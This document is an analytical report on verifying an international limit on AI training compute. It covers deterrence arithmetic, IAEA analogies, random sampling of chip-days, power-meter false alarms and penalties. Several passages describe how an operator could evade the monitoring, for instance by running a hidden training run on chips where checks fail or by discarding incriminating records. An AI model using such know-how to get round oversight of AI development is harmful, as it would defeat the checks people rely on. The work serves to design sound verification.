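Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 0.5. A detection rate of 17% is enough if G is 30, but 72% is needed if G is 80. If G is 110, even certain detection is not enough, because the state may succeed before anyone can respond. The same would be true of a government that expected a lasting advantage from one forbidden AI model.

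Inspections make cheating more likely to be detected, but they can also show a rival where to attack or how to win the arms race. An agreement is possible only if a state can allow enough access to deter cheating without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman tested this claim on arms races that accounted for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in the open and could be counted by spies. They failed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have tracked what the factories were making. Britain opposed inspections, partly because it feared they would expose how low its military stocks had fallen.

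In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow his regime. Iraq blocked the inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that it was hiding weapons.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded after negotiators dropped a demand for inspections "anytime anywhere". The United States instead proposed access to one missile factory and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving it without revealing the details of permitted ones. Harack and colleagues cite this treaty as evidence that new verification methods can make new agreements possible. But the method was only part of the explanation, because Soviet leaders had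 also concluded that their generals exaggerated the danger of inspections. The severity of the conflict between inspection and secrecy therefore depends on what leaders believe as well as on what inspectors see, which makes the theory hard to test before a negotiation ends.

Coe and Vaynman expect agreement to be easier with a neutral inspector, better remote sensing, or more open societies. Remote sensing is the least promising for AI, because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is computing. Daley adds that better analysis can make agreement harder. A rival could use AI to infer the pace of a laboratory's experiments from harmless-looking compliance reports, or store the reports until a stronger system could learn more from them. The operator would then want to release less, while the verifier would ask for more. Daley wants tests of how much sensitive information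 each monitoring method leaks, including when someone combines its reports with other data.

How much doubt to accept is also a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no measurement showed that either number was right. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

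### IAEA methods applied to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 IAEA tools one by one with possible AI counterparts, instead of asking whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". The comparison covers technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon work could start, and Krawec describes three tools in detail.

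| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database of public information | Public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and company disclosures | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by AI companies about compute, audits and misuse | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at each site | Confidential list of all hardware in each data centre | Low |

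The IAEA's database collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks them by relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI development without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI's tracker of large data centres is already a partial version.

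The ratings describe how easily someone could start using a tool, not how many violations it would catch. The easiest tool reveals only public information. The hardware list would help most with enforcing a compute limit, but it needs an international body that can compel companies to report. Krawec also finds that the IAEA's strength is comparing states' reports with inspectors' measurements and information from other sources. AI inspectors could do the same, although at present they would have very few measurements to compare.

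### Where the comparison fails

Separated plutonium has few civilian uses, so finding it in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a violation. Finding a thousand undeclared AI chips is weaker evidence, because they may belong to a company that forgot to file a form.

Nuclear accounting also assumes that theft reduces the amount of material left. Copying a model leaves the original intact, and no inventory of chips will show a loss. Once copies of a model exist, seizing the data centre where it was trained doesn't undo the violation. Daley argues that detecting a training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

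An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. They could take that long because the earthquakes they had to distinguish from nuclear explosions did not change in the meantime. Negotiators of AI limits have less time, because a compute threshold can lose much of its meaning within a year.

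START inspectors visited military bases, but private companies own most AI chips. A government would have to make its companies admit a rival's inspectors, and each company has its own secrets to protect. IAEA inspections are a closer precedent in this respect, because the agency already inspects civilian nuclear plants through agreements with their governments.

The IAEA's authority is weakest over the states that matter most for AI, the United States and China. It applies safeguards there only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Under an AI agreement, both countries would have to accept far wider inspections than they allow for their nuclear industries.

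## How the kinds of evidence combine into an enforceable limit

Suppose two states, each with a million registered and monitored AI chips, agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Operators must declare every training run, and each state may check a random sample of the other's work. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as an H100 does at 40% utilisation, gets through about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run at the limit would therefore need

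10^25 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 290,000 chip-days

A million chips provide 100 million chip-days in 100 days, so the run would use 0.29% of them, equivalent to 2,900 chips running for the whole period.

The verifier picks 1,000 chip-days at random, after the operator has committed to its records of them. For each one, the operator supplies the recorded data, and trusted computers re-run some of the work. If every chip is registered and every check is reliable, the chance that at least one check falls on the hidden run is

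1 − (1 − 0.0029)^1000 ≈ 94%

The computing cost is small. Even repeating all 1,000 chip-days in full would cost about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

An operator can't lower its chance of being caught by training more slowly or by using more chips for less time. The verifier checks one chip-day in 100,000, so any run of 290,000 chip-days receives 2.9 checks on average. At ten checks a day, the verifier has an even chance of checking the run within 24 days, when the run has used about a quarter of the compute needed to break the limit. Because the operator would not yet have exceeded the limit, the agreement has to make undeclared training of any size a violation.

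The number of checks depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need 10,000 checks for the same assurance. If training became six times as efficient each year, preventing developers from training equally capable models would take about 6,000 checks after one year and 36,000 after two.

### When chips are missing or checks fail

The 94% figure assumes that the operator does the whole run on registered chips and that any check that falls on the run detects it. The table shows how the figure changes if either assumption is false.

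| Share of the run on unregistered chips | Every check works | Half of checks work | One check in ten works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 76% | 25% |
| Half | 76% | 52% | 13% |
| 90% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More checks can make up for unreliable ones, as long as the failures are random. If each check misses one violation in ten by chance, detection falls only from 94% to 93%. But suppose the checks never work on one particular tenth of the chips, perhaps because those chips serve customers whose contracts forbid the operator to keep their text. The hidden run needs only 0.29% of the fleet, so an operator who knew which chips those were could put the whole run on them, and the sample would never detect it. The average detection rate can therefore mislead, and the verifier needs to know the rate for the part of the fleet where checks work worst.

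No number of random checks can find a run done entirely on unregistered chips. Such a run would need 2,900 chips for 100 days, or about 800 for a year. The 2,900 chips would draw about 3 megawatts, and the satellite program described earlier missed every site below 10 megawatts in its test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four routes to verification: audits by people, software records, hardware attestation of the work done, and protection for whistleblowers. The first three work mainly at sites the verifier already knows about, so finding hidden chips would depend much more on whistleblowers, sales records and intelligence.

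Several weak methods can be more effective in combination. Suppose informants had a 30% chance of exposing the hidden site, and sales records and electricity data had a 20% chance each. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The methods may also fail together, because a state that can keep its staff quiet can probably also disguise its purchases.

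The detection rate needed to deter violations depends on the penalty. By the rule given at the start, an operator facing a 94% chance of detection is deterred by a penalty of about 6% of what it hopes to gain. At a 25% chance, the penalty must exceed three times the gain, and at a 3% chance, it must exceed 32 times the gain.

### False alarms across a million chips

Monitoring every chip continuously, instead of checking a thousand chip-days, could give a verifier millions of false alarms a day. The single-chip power monitor that Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour, or 2.7 million a day. If each alarm took ten minutes to clear, about 19,000 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

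This estimate extrapolates from a single alarm on one chip in 8.8 hours, so it shows only the scale of the problem. That result is statistically compatible with about 3,000 to 630,000 alarms an hour across the fleet. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. The monitor's test included less than half an hour of text generation, so the rate on busy chips could be anywhere from zero to several million an hour.

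Requiring three suspicious windows out of five had already filtered out the briefest anomalies. Kimpson also tried other rules, from two windows in three to five in five. All of them detected every hidden training episode, with at most two false alarms during text generation and four during idling. But these rules cover only a few seconds, and a verifier looking for a run that lasts 100 days can wait much longer. It could follow up only when the same chip raises an alarm in each of six successive hours. If false alarms were independent and came at the measured rate, about one or two chips in a million would meet that condition by chance in any six-hour period, whereas the same million chips would raise almost 700,000 individual false alarms.

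The errors would not be fully independent. Kimpson's monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on one day and 0.1% on another, so a change in conditions could affect a whole building for hours. But some errors look fixable. The five text-generation windows that the monitor wrongly flagged were each the first in their recording, which suggests that it is less reliable when work has just started.

Comparing alarms across chips would also help. During idling, the monitor was in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time, so at a site with 10,000 chips, around ten might be in alarm by chance at any moment. A hidden run on 2,900 chips would keep nearly all of them in alarm for weeks.

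A meter on each site's power supply would give far fewer alarms to begin with. To reach a verdict over a whole day, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive five-minute windows. For each window, they work out the share p of honest windows that look at least as much like training. They convert it into a score,

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiply the scores together, raising an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window as suspicious as the top 1% of honest ones scores 5, so five of these in a row would be enough. An ordinary window with p = 50% scores 0.7 and pulls the product back down. In theory, an honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

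In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest days produced a false alarm. If a country's million chips were divided among 100 sites, that rate would mean about one false alarm a week nationwide, or one every 2 to 20 days allowing for statistical error. The meter detected training that accounted for as little as 20% of a site's computing load. A run on 2,900 chips would make up 29% of a 10,000-chip site but only 3% of a site ten times larger, which is well below the smallest share Kimpson and colleagues tested. Large sites would therefore need meters on smaller groups of chips.

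The verifier could use the site meter to decide where to look more closely and the chip monitors to find the group of chips responsible. This reduces false alarms, but a run that gets past the meter escapes. The best disguise in the simulation got past it 13% of the time over a day. It would be safer to continue the random checks everywhere, whatever the meters show.

Re-running recorded work can then clear most of the remaining alarms without an inspector. At 114,000 alarms an hour, repeating one minute of work for each would occupy about 1,900 chips, or 0.19% of the fleet. The re-runs would also sometimes fail on honest work. If they did so 0.055% of the time, the average rate Su and colleagues found for their training check, about 60 alarms an hour would remain unresolved.

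### Telling a fault from cheating

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives two examples of malfunctions, a cosmic ray that flips a bit and evaluation software that misjudges an unusual case. If the verifier excuses every failure as a malfunction, a cheater can use the same excuse, but if it treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

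This matters because Cankaya's design relies on deterrence. It assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, an opponent who cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Random sampling can work against such an opponent because it loses if a single attempt is discovered, whereas a defender would have to stop every attack by an opponent who doesn't mind being seen. However, a covert adversary can practise in secret on a copy of the verification system until it finds a method that works reliably. It also has much less to fear from discovery if it can blame a fault.

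The number of failed checks gives some evidence of whether an operator is hiding a run. Suppose 0.055% of honest checks fail at random. An honest operator would then average 0.55 failures in 1,000 checks, and an operator with a hidden run at the limit would average about 3.4. A verifier that initially put the probability of such a run at 5% should update it as follows.

| Failed checks out of 1,000 | Probability of a hidden run |
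| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 82% |

A single failure makes the verifier less suspicious than it was at the start, because a run of that size would usually cause more than one. But these numbers are right only if failures are independent, and they depend on the verifier's initial suspicion, which two rivals would not agree on.

To settle more cases, the verifier could check 20 other chips connected to the one that failed, for the same hour. If a random hardware error caused the failure, the chance of finding another failure among them is about 1%. If the chip was part of a hidden run, most of them should fail too. An undeclared software update could also make a whole group fail, but then the mismatch should disappear when the verifier repeats the work with the updated software. The verifier can test an explanation like this instead of taking the operator's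 word for it.

Power alarms need this kind of follow-up even more. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates, so even an alarm that correctly detects training computation doesn't show that anyone has trained a model.

Cankaya wants engineers to test the system before the agreement starts, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. Cankaya has yet to work out the procedure for tracing alarms, but it would require the operator to disclose more at each step until it established whether the cause was technical error or malice. The last steps may require access to secrets that even an innocent operator would refuse to show, and refusing would make the operator look guilty.

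### What should follow each finding

An agreement could match its response to the strength of the evidence. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Finding | Possible innocent cause | Next step | If nobody can explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power alarm | New software, unusual load | Re-run the recorded work | More checks at that site |
| Re-run doesn't match | Hardware error, wrong software version | Check neighbouring chips; repeat with corrected settings | Inspectors visit; the affected chips stop work |
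| Operator can't produce data that match its hash | Failed storage | Look for copies; examine the storage | Count the missing work as undeclared |
| Unregistered chips | Clerical mistake | Register and seal them; trace the purchase | Remove or destroy them; search for more |
| Undeclared training run | Few | Stop the run; secure all checkpoints | Penalties; the other state may suspend its own limits |

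The agreement would have to penalize a missing record at least as severely as a record of a violation, or a cheater would discard any record that showed one. It could allow a small quota of storage failures, but the quota would have to be well below 0.29% of the records. Otherwise, an operator could discard exactly the records that covered its hidden run.

The parties also need somewhere to raise a finding before they act on it. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September might serve for this (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

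Penalties are harder to design. If the verifier discovers a run after a month, stopping it and securing the checkpoints removes much of the gain. Once the operator has copied the finished model, the other state can only punish the violation or abandon its own restraint. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Threats could also help enforce a deal, but China would want comparable leverage over American violations, and neither side would want a technical mismatch to trigger retaliation.

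### How much is enough, and how soon

Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Their executive summary gives the time as five years. They think agreements to pool AI resources can be verified now, and expect detailed rules on AI weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years.

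They reached this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Besides training spread across small sites, they assumed that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the estimate is of what an effort could achieve, and the effort so far looks so small that it is not clear the five years have begun. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes a workshop on treaty verification with about 40 participants as the first of its kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, counts more than 100 researchers and engineers.

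Cankaya disagrees about what a verifier must know, and expects that checking only a model's total compute, or the split between training and inference, will not stop covert development. Cankaya thinks the system should instead record evidence that identifies every pass through a model. This would also let the system enforce rules such as keeping models' reasoning readable, approving each AI system before anyone uses it, and banning certain uses. Cankaya asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

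The worked example supports Cankaya's point about totals. Even the tightest power estimate described earlier left 5.9% of a chip's capacity unexplained. If the same share were unexplained across a million H100s, it would leave room for about 50 forbidden runs in 100 days. To catch one run, a verifier has to find out what particular chips were doing. But in this example the verifier doesn't need evidence about every use of every model. Under a treaty that limits only training, verifiers could ignore most of what customers ask, so less would be revealed.

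The AI Futures Project regards audited compute shares as a useful first step. The proposed audits could be wrong by about 6% of a company's compute, which in the example is enough for some 20 forbidden runs. They are therefore too imprecise to enforce this treaty, but they are meant to start sooner and within one country, where the government can punish executives for false figures. The project doesn't think a domestic slowdown is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international deal. Under this plan, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume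 development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

If such a pause became international today, the parties might have to switch off their chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, since the technical tools aren't ready. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. David claims no expertise, but the reasoning is sound for known sites, where a power meter can show that a building is off much more easily than it can show what a running building is computing. At $2 per chip-hour, idling a million chips would forgo $48 million of computing a day, or $4.8 billion over the 100 days. Even an expensive verification system could therefore pay for itself quickly if it let most of those chips keep serving customers.

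An intermediate option is to let chips run only approved models and do no training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports that AI 2040, the website that sets out the AI Futures Project's Plan A, recommends verifying inference first and training later. Lui accepts that inference-only verification could support a global pause on training, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. Verifying training is harder but would allow some training to continue. In the example, the verifier would not need to measure the size of a run if all training were banned, although operators could still use inference to produce data for later training.

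AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is much more optimistic about existing methods. It proposes digital monitoring together with inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the equipment. It compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to a plane trying to leave a runway unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison seems plausible for a company whose government wants to catch it. But a government that is hiding the run can choose which staff the inspectors meet, and may use a building they don't know about.

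Sceptics think false alarms or unregistered chips would defeat any such scheme. The worked example suggests that unregistered chips are the more serious problem. Longer observation, comparisons between chips and automatic re-runs could reduce false alarms by several orders of magnitude, though nobody has shown this on a real fleet. These methods don't help with unregistered chips, and a state would need to hide only about 0.3% of its chips to evade the limit.

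The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin in July 2026, acknowledges that many chips are untracked and that nobody knows exactly how many have been smuggled into China. He still thinks people give up on verification too quickly, often after less than a day's thought. He says that during the Cold War, the superpowers found they could prove they had scrapped bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that the two countries could similarly destroy matching amounts of computing capacity. This would show that both had given up something valuable, without requiring either to trust the other's software. However, it would not show how many chips remained hidden, and an undeclared stock would give a greater advantage as each side's declared stock shrank.
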